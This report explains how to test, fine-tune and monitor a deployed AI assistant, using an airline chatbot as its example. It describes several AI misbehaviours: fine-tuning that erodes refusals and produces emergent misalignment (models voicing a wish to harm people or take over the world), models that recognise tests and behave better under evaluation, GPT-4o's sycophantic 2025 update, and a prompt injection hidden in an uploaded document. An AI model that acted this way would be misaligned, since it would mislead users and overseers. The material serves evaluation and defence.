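Each average in the table comes from only 12 transcripts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. GPT-4o dates from 2024, Llama 4 Scout from 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, so the results may partly reflect progress in following instructions. That would support the view that better models need less engineering. The researchers also ran GPT-4o at temperature 0, which makes its output nearly deterministic, and the other two at their default settings.

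GPT-4o's four identical scores are also odd, and much less convincing than Claude's change. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the instructions with a separate conversation about a blood-pressure drug, in which GPT-4o states its confidence, its assumptions and how to check the answer. They give that conversation a 2. GPT-4o can evidently follow the instructions at least sometimes, so it seems worth ruling out a fault in the experiment's setup before concluding that the model doesn't respond to them.

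### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector is easy to make and switch off, but its effect varies from one request to the next. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier work in which vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction on average but had no effect on some requests and the opposite effect on others. A vector meant to make the airline's assistant firmer might therefore make it give in more easily to some passengers. Vectors also work less well when the prompt differs from the ones used to make them, and a high strength α can spoil the writing.

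Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions to find out why some behaviours are harder to steer. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose two pairs of examples give two-dimensional differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their average, (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but its cosine similarity with each is only 0.45. A developer would get the same steering vector in both cases, but in the second it describes neither difference well.

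This gives developers a check they can run before using a vector, but it is less clear what they should do if the vector fails. Braun compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Braun concludes that pushing activations in a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. The experiments used an old, small model and two-choice questions, so they don't show how often steering would fail in a current assistant's conversations. An airline that rents a model also usually can't access the model's activations, which this kind of steering requires.

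### Better at finance, worse at other things

Fine-tuning for one subject can make a model forget others. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, separately on questions about finance, medicine and law. They then measured its general skills as the average of three tests, covering exam questions in many subjects, everyday common sense and school science. They also tried a method designed to reduce forgetting:

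| Test | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Method to reduce forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| General skills after finance training | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| General skills after medical training | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| General skills after legal training | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced large gains in each subject and cost the model about six or seven points of general skill. (The original model should have the same general score in all three cases, but the reported scores differ by up to 1.5 points, so small differences in the table mean little.)

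The method to reduce forgetting first trains a copy of the model as a teacher. This training emphasizes tokens to which the original model gave low probability, while a KL penalty keeps the teacher close to the original. The original model then generates answers and, at each token, learns from the probabilities the teacher would have given. The training therefore corrects text the model would actually produce, including its mistakes. The method recovered between 65% and 84% of the lost general skill, but it scored about two points lower in the subject and took 1.7 times the computing time. Li and colleagues also found that forgetting persisted in a model with 4 billion weights, the largest they tested.

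An airline might not care if its assistant got worse at school science, but it would care if the assistant got worse at understanding a muddled complaint or following an unusual instruction. These tests are only a rough guide to those abilities.

In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) studied sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a task much closer to the airline's. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B picked the right category 69.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on this kind of sorting raised that by 7.7 points but lowered its score by 4.0 points on the many-subject exam and by 6.5 points on a varied test of 231 decisions, where it gave 15 more wrong answers.

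A broader training set, which included reasoning problems and long documents, still added 6.2 points on the sorting task. The model lost nothing on the exam and only 1.3 points on the varied test. Li and Wagle also trained it for about an eighth as many steps, so some of the improvement may come from less training rather than better data.

All these runs included KL penalties. Average performance on general text tasks didn't fall after the narrow training, so the penalties may have protected the model's writing better than its decisions. Li and Wagle developed their training sets partly by studying mistakes on the varied test, and they treat the comparison as exploratory.

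Whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the model. The same narrow training raised the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights from 22.2% to 64.0% on the sorting task, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model, scored 86.0% without fine-tuning. An airline that can afford to send every message to a model like that may have no reason to risk the side effects of fine-tuning.

### Harmless training data, weaker refusals

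Developers train general models to refuse dangerous requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken that training. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* As Das and colleagues describe the work, ten malicious examples were enough to stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from refusing. A few thousand examples from standard, harmless instruction datasets also reduced correct refusals by up to 30%, a more worrying result for ordinary deployers.

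Researchers have continued to find the effect in systems newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests of three models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to bypass the models' safety training from single digits to as much as 87.12%. This is close to a worst case, since the researchers had filtered the recordings by "proximity", presumably to harmful ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) summarizes earlier work in which benign fine-tuning increased harmful responses by only 6.51% for one common type of model.

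Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of a reply, or only a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning may also pull the model back towards what it learned in pre-training, or the new examples may resemble the safety examples closely enough to overwrite their effect. If the first tokens matter most, fine-tuning on thousands of polite, accurate chats that open with "Certainly, I can do that for you" could still make the model less safe.

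Das and colleagues tried to protect refusals by splitting a LoRA update into a part that affects safety and a part that doesn't, then penalising changes to the safety part more heavily. In their illustration, a change of size Δ₁ in a sensitive direction and Δ₂ in an insensitive one costs

9Δ₁² + Δ₂²,

so training mostly uses the cheap direction. They report that the method reduces the loss of safety behaviour by up to 50% without making the model worse at its task. That is a best case, and it still leaves half the damage. They also find the sensitive directions from the model's performance on the new task, then check that changes along them weaken refusals, so the method could overlook a direction that matters for safety but hardly affects the task.

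### Insecure code and violent answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Its answers included statements that it was willing to hurt people and wanted to take over the world. The researchers called this side effect emergent misalignment.

To check how common it is, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, separate copies of the same models on secure code. They then had each version complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence began with a friend's betrayal. A large DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the friend with a gun.

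GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. The effect was also less frequent than the original experiment had made it look. Eight questions chosen for their interesting answers produced misaligned replies about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for 48 questions fixed in advance.

The low count may be specific to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but misbehaved about 42% of the time after training on medical data. For the airline, bad advice is the more realistic danger. If staff in its old chats confidently told passengers they had no right to a refund when they did, a model trained on those chats might learn something broader than that one wrong rule.

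In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of these, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment. This offers some reassurance about clean data, but the team ran each combination only once and cites other studies in which individually harmless examples did cause misalignment.

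Schreiber and Goldstein tested two remedies and reviewed others:

| Remedy | Reported effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training early | In 5 of 7 affected runs, no detectable misalignment with at least 90% of the task learned; 75% and 87% learned in the other two | Someone has to test for misalignment during training |
| Much smaller training steps (GPT-4o) | 76.5% less misalignment, with 97.7% of task performance kept | Nearly a quarter of the misalignment remains |
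| Inoculation prompting (GPT-4.1-mini) | Misalignment down from about 20% to about 3% | Targeted prompts can bring much of it back |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | About a tenfold reduction | Needs access to the model's internals and a person to interpret them |

Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model learns to behave badly only when asked. The deployer then leaves the request out. Concept ablation fine-tuning suppresses internal features linked to unwanted concepts during training.

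Early stopping works because the models learned most of the task before they became misaligned. It's probably the most practical remedy for a deployer who controls the training, but the reported success may be overstated. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from the version trained on secure code, a criterion that could miss a small difference. They also used the same test to choose the stopping point and measure the result.

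In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were less successful. They varied the training schedule but found no strong run that was better aligned and fit the training data equally well. The two results may be compatible, since a partly trained model can do a task nearly as well as the final version while fitting the training examples less closely.

Another remedy is to retrain the damaged model on good examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after 40 examples and then to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They studied one model in depth,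 but anyone who claims a quick recovery should check whether the good and bad examples differ in incidental ways, such as length.

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example of partial recovery in a model that describes images. After harmful training, the model invented a skydiving scene that wasn't in the picture, and a model judge gave the answer a misalignment score of 95. After further training on harmless data, its description was stereotyped and judgmental and scored 55.

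A remedy can also leave a problem that the standard tests miss. Domingues and colleagues cite interventions after which models passed those tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful training data. They also found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could behave quite differently, for example in how often they deceived people or gave dangerous advice. An airline that saw only the overall rate wouldn't know whether its assistant had become more likely to lie about refunds or to insult passengers.

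## How much testing an application needs

Since steering can change behaviour the airline was happy with, the airline has to test the whole assistant before passengers use it. It can't try every possible conversation, so it has to choose which cases to test and how many clean results are enough. It might need 30 or 30,000, depending on how often it can tolerate a failure.

### Building the airline's test

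Singapore AISI's July 2026 guidance starts with risks. Evaluators should ask what the application can do, how each feature could fail, which failures the safeguards don't cover, and what would happen if the safeguards failed. The airline's list might include cancelling the wrong booking, sending a refund to a stranger's card, inventing a refund rule and revealing one passenger's itinerary to another. It should also include refusing a refund that a passenger is owed, which is easy to forget when listing things an assistant shouldn't do.

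The next step is to divide the assistant's work into categories, of which there can be many. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a simulated test of how models handle complaints, started from 78,864 customer-care dialogues with four US airlines and identified eight stages of a customer's journey and 44 categories of complaint. Singapore AISI recommends mapping the categories before choosing any test cases, then picking a suitable number of cases from each.

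Within each category, the airline needs ordinary, rare and hostile cases. It can sample ordinary cases from past chats, as it did for annotation. Its staff can write rare ones, such as a ticket bought 23 hours ago in another time zone or a flight that a storm has delayed past midnight. For hostile cases, a tester might log in with a stolen password or upload a doctor's note that contains a hidden instruction to approve the refund.

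The test copy of the assistant needs the real one's memory as well as its tools. If the assistant remembers earlier chats, some test passengers need a history, such as a refund the assistant promised yesterday. The booking database also has to be large enough to allow realistic mistakes. τ-bench's invented airline, for example, has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes Thinkingbox, a test environment that restores the database before every attempt. Without that step, a booking cancelled in one test could change the result of the next.

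Real tools also break. Singapore AISI warns that they may return garbled data or become unavailable, and the Princeton paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests how agents handle such failures by making tools time out. It also tests changes that should be harmless, such as a new date format. An assistant that then reads 3 April as 4 March could cancel the wrong flight.

The airline should grade both the result and how the assistant reached it. If the policy requires an identity check before a refund, the order of steps matters. Otherwise, Singapore AISI advises against requiring one sequence, since an assistant may find another valid one. Thinkingbox passes an attempt only if the database contains all the required changes and no others. Many failed attempts ended normally after the assistant had made valid changes, so a tester who looked only for error messages would have missed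 these failures.

The airline should set its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, if it learns a week before launch that the assistant gets 3% of refunds wrong, 3% may start to look acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the first run, and for more runs where mistakes have greater consequences. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, also asks evaluators to state how uncertain their estimates may be.

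Each serious harm needs its own threshold. The Princeton researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average. Each category of cases needs its own threshold too. If shared bookings make up 2% of the cases and the assistant fails half of them, the overall pass rate falls by only one point.

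### Three hundred clean results

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the application performs overall, then fix the application and retest it until those failures are resolved. But the airline still has to decide how many tests without such a failure are enough.

Suppose the assistant fails in a proportion p of conversations. Its chance of getting through n independent conversations without a failure is

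(1 − p)^n.

The airline wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a clean run would be good evidence that the rate is lower than p:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3/p. The exact formula gives these numbers:

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed | A possible use |
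|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Drafting replies that an employee checks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Cancelling orders in an online shop |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Quoting baggage rules to passengers |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Cancelling airline tickets |

If an assistant completes 300 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. This means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

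The formula includes the failure rate the airline can tolerate but not the model's general score. A better model is more likely to pass, but it needs just as many tests without a failure to support the same claim. Its failure rate must be well below the threshold for it to have a good chance of passing. An assistant that fails in one of every 200 conversations has half the failure rate that the 1% threshold allows, but it would get through 299 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. If it failed in one of every 1,000, the chance would be 74%.

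If the airline allows one failure, it needs about 475 tests to support the same 1% claim, and if it allows two, about 630. It has to choose how many failures to allow before testing, because a team that keeps adding tests until the results look good will pass bad assistants more than 5% of the time. If the airline fixes a failure it found, it needs to test on a new sample, because rerunning the same 300 cases can't support a claim about all conversations.

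### Ten versions of the same case

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and represent actual use. Suppose the airline writes 30 situations and has a model reword each one ten times. If the assistant's success depends entirely on the situation, the airline has 30 independent tests, not 300, and passing all of them supports a failure rate below about 10%. Wording usually matters a little too, so the effective number of independent tests is somewhere between 30 and 300.

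More tests don't help if they leave out the conversations in which the assistant tends to fail. Suppose 2% of conversations happen during storms, and the assistant gets a fifth of those wrong, as the earlier model did when it confused a scheduled departure with an actual one. Its overall failure rate is 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000. An airline that tested it on 30,000 chats from quiet months could find no failures and wrongly conclude that the rate was below one in 10,000.

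NIST AI 800-3, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. It warns that the two may differ meaningfully. Even the wider set may not represent the questions that a particular airline's passengers ask.

The number of tests needed also depends on how many failures the grader misses. If a model judge misses 30% of them, the airline needs about 430 tests with no detected failures to support the 1% claim, even if everything else is right.

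### Getting by with fewer tests

The airline may already have good reason to trust the assistant. Suppose the model's record elsewhere suggests a 90% chance that it almost never makes this kind of mistake, and a 10% chance that it makes it in 1% of conversations. After 75 tests without this mistake, the chance that the model has the 1% error rate falls below 5%. Strong prior evidence could therefore reduce the number of tests needed from 299 to 75, which is probably the best argument for considering a model's general performance when deciding how much to test it.

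But the 90% starting estimate has to apply to this airline's policy and tools. If the policy is unusual and a fair starting estimate was only 50%, the same 75 tests would leave a 32% chance that the assistant is the bad kind. An airline has much better grounds for starting at 90% if it adopts a product already in use at five similar airlines than if it has only the model's benchmark scores.

The airline can sometimes focus its testing on conversations where a failure can happen. Suppose it wants fewer than one refund in 10,000 conversations to reach a stranger's card, and only the 2% of passengers who ask to change their payment card create that risk. The assistant must then fail in fewer than one in 200 of those conversations, and about 600 tests of them without a failure are enough. Random testing would need 30,000 conversations, of which 29,400 would involve no such request. The smaller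 number is enough only if the assistant never changes the card without a request, so the airline should also check a sample of the other conversations.

Shared components can reduce the testing needed even further. If several companies use the same software to compare the refund card with the booking, they can pool their evidence that it works. The software is ordinary code, so an engineer can also read it and test each rule directly. Suppose 300 tests without a failure show that the assistant attempts a wrongful refund in fewer than one in 100 conversations, and another 300 show that the software misses fewer than one in 100 such attempts. Together, these results suggest that a wrongful refund gets through in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations, although the confidence in this combined claim may be as low as 90%.

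This works only if the check was tested on the kinds of attempts the assistant makes. If the assistant and the check rely on the same outdated record of the passenger's card, both will fail.

Hostile testing is another efficient way to find faults. A tester who knows that the assistant struggles with shared bookings might find more faults in 50 conversations than in 5,000 random ones. But if the tester finds none, the airline can't use the formula to estimate a failure rate from those 50 conversations, because the tester didn't choose them at random.

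### One success isn't reliability

An assistant can get a case right in testing and then fail when a passenger makes the identical request. If it has a 95% chance of success each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight is

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66.

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can run automatic tests and keep the version that works. It is misleading for an airline, whose passengers would have to live with the failed attempts. In 2024, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. With c successes in n runs of a task, the estimate is

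C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If three of four runs succeed, for instance, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5.

Li and Ko's team ran 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes, 20 times each on 18 models. The table also includes the ratio that *SEATauBench* (2026) uses to compare repeated success with single success:

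| Model | One attempt succeeds | All 20 succeed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 0.21 |

Claude is only nine points ahead of Kimi on a single attempt, but the number of tasks it completes on every attempt is well over twice Kimi's. Qwen completes 89.35% of tasks at least once in 20 attempts, so pass@20 would make it look excellent.

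If Claude had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row. Instead, it always succeeded on nearly half the tasks and averaged about 36% on the rest. The 66% calculated earlier also assumes the same chance of success on every request. An assistant that always succeeds on 95% of request types and always fails on the other 5% has a pass^8 of 95%.

Most passengers can still get a good result when pass^20 is low, because a passenger who asks once faces only the single-attempt success rate. Pass^k matters more when the same kind of request keeps coming in or one job requires many similar steps. A low value is still a reason to test each case more than once.

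Stable average scores don't show that an assistant handles each case consistently. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* reports little variation across five runs of 100 scenarios with three models. That supports its overall scores, but an assistant could fail the same number of passengers in every run without failing the same passengers.

Repeated runs also can't replace new cases. Three hundred successful runs of one cancellation show that the assistant handles that cancellation reliably, but not how it would handle a storm.

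### Three kinds of testing at NIST

NIST compared several ways of testing the same applications in a pilot called ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's needs, or plan travel. NIST (2025) chose these harmless tasks partly to represent more serious ones. Spoilers, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

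The pilot used three kinds of testing:

- In model testing, an engineer sent the application a fixed script of prompts, such as a request for a barbecue recipe that suits someone with a nut allergy.
- In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules.
- In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task and then filled in a questionnaire.

NIST wanted to measure contextual robustness, meaning how well an application maintains its performance across different real-world settings and user expectations. Its measure, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), combines experts' judgments of the conversations with the testers' own opinions. It converts them to a risk score from 0 to 10, averages them within each kind of testing (using medians for field testing), and takes the worst of the three results as the overall score. NIST published three examples:

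| Kind of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application in the table does a different task, so the table can't show which one is best. But within each column, the results depended heavily on the kind of testing. A deployer that relied on the script would have thought the travel planner and TV guide less risky than the other tests suggested, and the meal planner much riskier.

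Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, suggest several explanations for the meal planner's results. Its users may have missed faults that experts noticed, the application may struggle with single scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble real meal planning. The script contained only eight prompts, and some read like replies in the middle of a conversation. In field testing, users rated the meal planner's risk at 2.03 and experts rated it at 3.56, which fits the first explanation. But users of the TV guide rated its risk higher than experts did, at 5.00 against 3.58, so user satisfaction can be misleading in either direction.

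Recurring problems included stilted dialogue, unnecessary information and broken rules. The rule violations included both withholding permitted information and giving out prohibited information. CoRIx's averages give a rambling answer the same weight as a broken rule, which seems wrong for an airline. NIST plans to explore using weights.

The pilot was small, with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, and its scores come without margins of error. Greenberg and colleagues therefore advise against using them to rank models. They also acknowledge that such testing can require a large upfront investment. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for certification, so a good CoRIx score wouldn't show that an application was ready for release.

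NIST has since moved further towards tests that organisations design for themselves. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, published in August 2026, sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

### When the assistant recognises the test

All these methods assume that the assistant behaves the same way in a test as it does with passengers. That assumption is becoming less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

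An airline's assistant might recognise a test from passengers called "Test User 7", booking numbers in sequence, or customers who always explain themselves perfectly. Suppose it recognises 80% of 300 test cases and behaves perfectly in those, whatever it does in real use. Only the other 60 cases are evidence of how it treats passengers, so a run with no failures supports a failure rate below about 5%, not 1%. If it recognises all 300, the run provides no evidence about real use.

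This can happen without deliberate deception. Developers train models partly on artificial tasks, so a model may have learned to be more careful in settings that look like those tasks. Simulated customers can also be easier to deal with than real ones. Thinkingbox's simulated users, for example, always cooperate and never change their goal, unlike many real customers with cancelled flights.

The airline can reduce the problem by copying the style and records of real chats, with personal details replaced. It can also run pairs of cases that differ only in whether they contain obvious signs of a test. If the assistant breaks more rules when those signs are missing, its earlier clean results are much less reassuring. Even if it doesn't, it may still be responding to a sign the airline didn't think to remove.

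A supervised launch gives better evidence. The assistant talks to real passengers and proposes each cancellation, but an employee has to approve it. An airline with 1,000 such conversations a day would collect 30,000 real test cases in a month. But the employees have to check each proposal carefully, and someone who has approved 500 correct ones in a row may stop doing so.

### Testing in proportion to the risk

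Broad testing takes a lot of time. If a person takes two minutes to check a conversation, 300 take ten hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours. Supporting a 1% claim separately for each of the 44 complaint categories would take more than 13,000 conversations, before any repeats. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, also notes that repeated trials can use a lot of computing power, especially when agents rely on tools or work together. Most testers in Singapore's assurance pilot ran only a few hundred cases, which could at best support claims of around 1%.

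A low-risk application may not merit this effort. Suppose an airline handles a million conversations a year and each wrongful cancellation costs it $400. Reducing the rate of wrongful cancellations from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 10,000 saves $360,000 a year, which could easily pay for 1,000 hours of checking. A small shop with 10,000 conversations a year and a cost of $5 per mistake would save $45 from the same reduction, which is too little to justify running 30,000 tests.

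For an internal tool that drafts 500 letters a year, 30,000 tests would equal 60 years of use. Thirty test drafts without errors and an employee who reads every letter are probably enough. Singapore AISI likewise advises evaluators with limited resources to start with a small, focused sample, and reserves more thorough testing for higher-risk applications.

The deployer has to look at how people will use the application before calling it low-risk. A meal planner could suggest a dangerous recipe to someone with a nut allergy. A shop's assistant may have access to every customer's address, and disclosing one could do more harm than getting an order wrong. Listing the possible harms and trying 20 or 30 awkward cases takes an afternoon, and is often enough to show whether the application needs a larger test.

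## Whether the evidence survives change, and who must renew it

Test results describe the version of the assistant that the airline tested. A year later, the assistant may run on a different model, quote different fare rules and remember thousands of passengers' earlier chats. Even an assistant that can correct its own mistakes needs further testing, because the airline has to know whether each change made it better or worse.

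### What each change invalidates

How much of its evidence the airline loses depends on what changed:

| What changes | Results that no longer hold | What the airline can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All tests of the assistant's behaviour, and any correction worked out for a model judge | The test cases, and tests of ordinary software such as the refund-card check |
| The standing instructions | Possibly all tests of behaviour | The same |
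| A document the assistant looks up | Cases that depend on that document, or on one that the search now ranks below it | Most other results, after a spot check |
| The assistant's memory | Results for passengers with a stored history | Results for new passengers |
| The weights, through learning from feedback | All tests of behaviour, after every update | Results for an earlier version, if the airline can go back to it |

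Editing a document can also make the answers in the test set wrong. When the airline extends free cancellation from 24 hours to 48, it owes a refund to the passenger who booked 25 hours ago, but an assistant that refuses the refund would still pass the old test.

Memory is easy to overlook because it changes without anyone releasing an update. Suppose a passenger mentions in March that she has travel insurance, and the assistant stores this. In June she buys an uninsured ticket, asks to cancel it, and gets a refund because of the old note. The model and instructions have not changed since March, and a test with a blank memory would not reveal the error. The airline would therefore need to test the assistant with histories that include outdated notes and false claims.

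If the assistant learns from feedback every night, Monday's results strictly apply only to Monday's version. One night's learning probably changes little, so the results are still some evidence about Tuesday's version. After three months, they may provide almost no evidence about the version then in use.

### The case for a system that corrects itself

The best argument for adaptability is that no tester can foresee every case. An assistant that never changes also becomes outdated as the airline introduces new fares and passengers find new ways to ask about them. Real conversations reveal these problems and how often each occurs. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts learning from real-world data among the greatest potential benefits of machine learning.

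For example, the airline might start selling a ticket that passengers can cancel for a voucher but not for cash. The old tests don't cover this ticket. If a few dozen passengers correct the assistant, it could learn this rule before anyone at the airline thinks to test for it.

But the correction comes only after some mistakes. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000 and one affected passenger in ten complains. On average, the assistant will make the mistake ten times over 100,000 conversations before the first complaint. Ten mistakes may be fine for a misquoted baggage allowance, but not for cancelled tickets that passengers can't buy back.

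The assistant can also learn the wrong lesson, because the passengers it hears from may be pleased with a mistake. Someone who gets a refund they weren't owed won't complain. Suppose training rewards each reply with

R = a × (1 if the reply follows the policy, otherwise 0) + b × (chance of a thumbs-up).

A passenger who doesn't qualify asks for a refund. In such cases, 10% of passengers give a thumbs-up to a polite refusal, and 90% give one to a refund:

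| Weights | Reward for refusing | Reward for refunding |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| a = 0.7, b = 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With the first weights, training favours refusing the refund. If the developer later gives the policy slightly less weight, training favours granting the forbidden refund, even though neither the policy nor the passengers have changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

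OpenAI gave a similar explanation for an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw. It released the update in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the product had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no measurements to support it.

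OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the company's published specification for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

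A bigger user trial might not have helped, because the trial measured whether people liked the replies, and an overly agreeable model can do well on that measure. More users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, in which it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The recovery somewhat supports the argument from adaptability, since real use revealed a fault that the tests had missed. OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. But people noticed the problem and reversed the update, and user feedback had probably helped cause the problem.

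OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to let some users choose to try certain updates early.

### Eleven days in late 2026

A deployer that rents its model may have to replace it even if the application is working well. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It may give only two weeks' notice for preview models, and it can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, six months after giving notice and about 16 months after releasing the model.

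OpenAI has also changed the replacement it recommends. In early August 2026, it was directing GPT-5 customers to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by mid-November its schedule listed GPT-6.1 Sol. An airline that spent the summer testing the first replacement would have to test again if it wanted to use the second.

Some customers have less time. For several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the schedule lists notice on 14 October 2026 and closure on 14 January 2027. It gives no reason why the interval is only three months.

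OpenAI is also closing its hosted evaluation platform, which some of these customers would have used to compare the old model with the new one. It announced in June that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October 2026 and that the platform would shut down on 30 November, eleven days before GPT-5 does. The developer guide shows the closure notice and also says such tests are essential, "especially when upgrading or trying new models".

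OpenAI (2026) recommends the open-source tool Promptfoo and explains how to rebuild tests in it by hand. OpenAI also advises customers to validate any rebuilt grader, especially a model judge, before using it to decide whether an application has become worse.

The airline should therefore avoid changing the model and the grader at the same time. Suppose it gets these pass rates:

| Model | Old grader | New grader |
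|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 91% |
| Replacement | Not tested | 90% |

Three of the four points between the 94% and the 90% came from the grader. Without the 91%, the airline might conclude that the replacement was four points worse. To get the 91%, it has to run GPT-5 through the new tool before access to the model ends, or at least save GPT-5's test conversations so that the new grader can mark them later.

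### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

A regression test is more informative if the airline compares the two versions case by case, not just by their overall scores. Here is an invented result for 1,000 cases:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 930 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |

The pass rate rose from 95% to 96%, with 30 cases newly passing and 20 newly failing. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in five, so the improvement may be chance. Someone should also read the 20 new failures. If the new version sent a refund to a stranger's card in even one of them, the airline may have to reject the update despite its better score.

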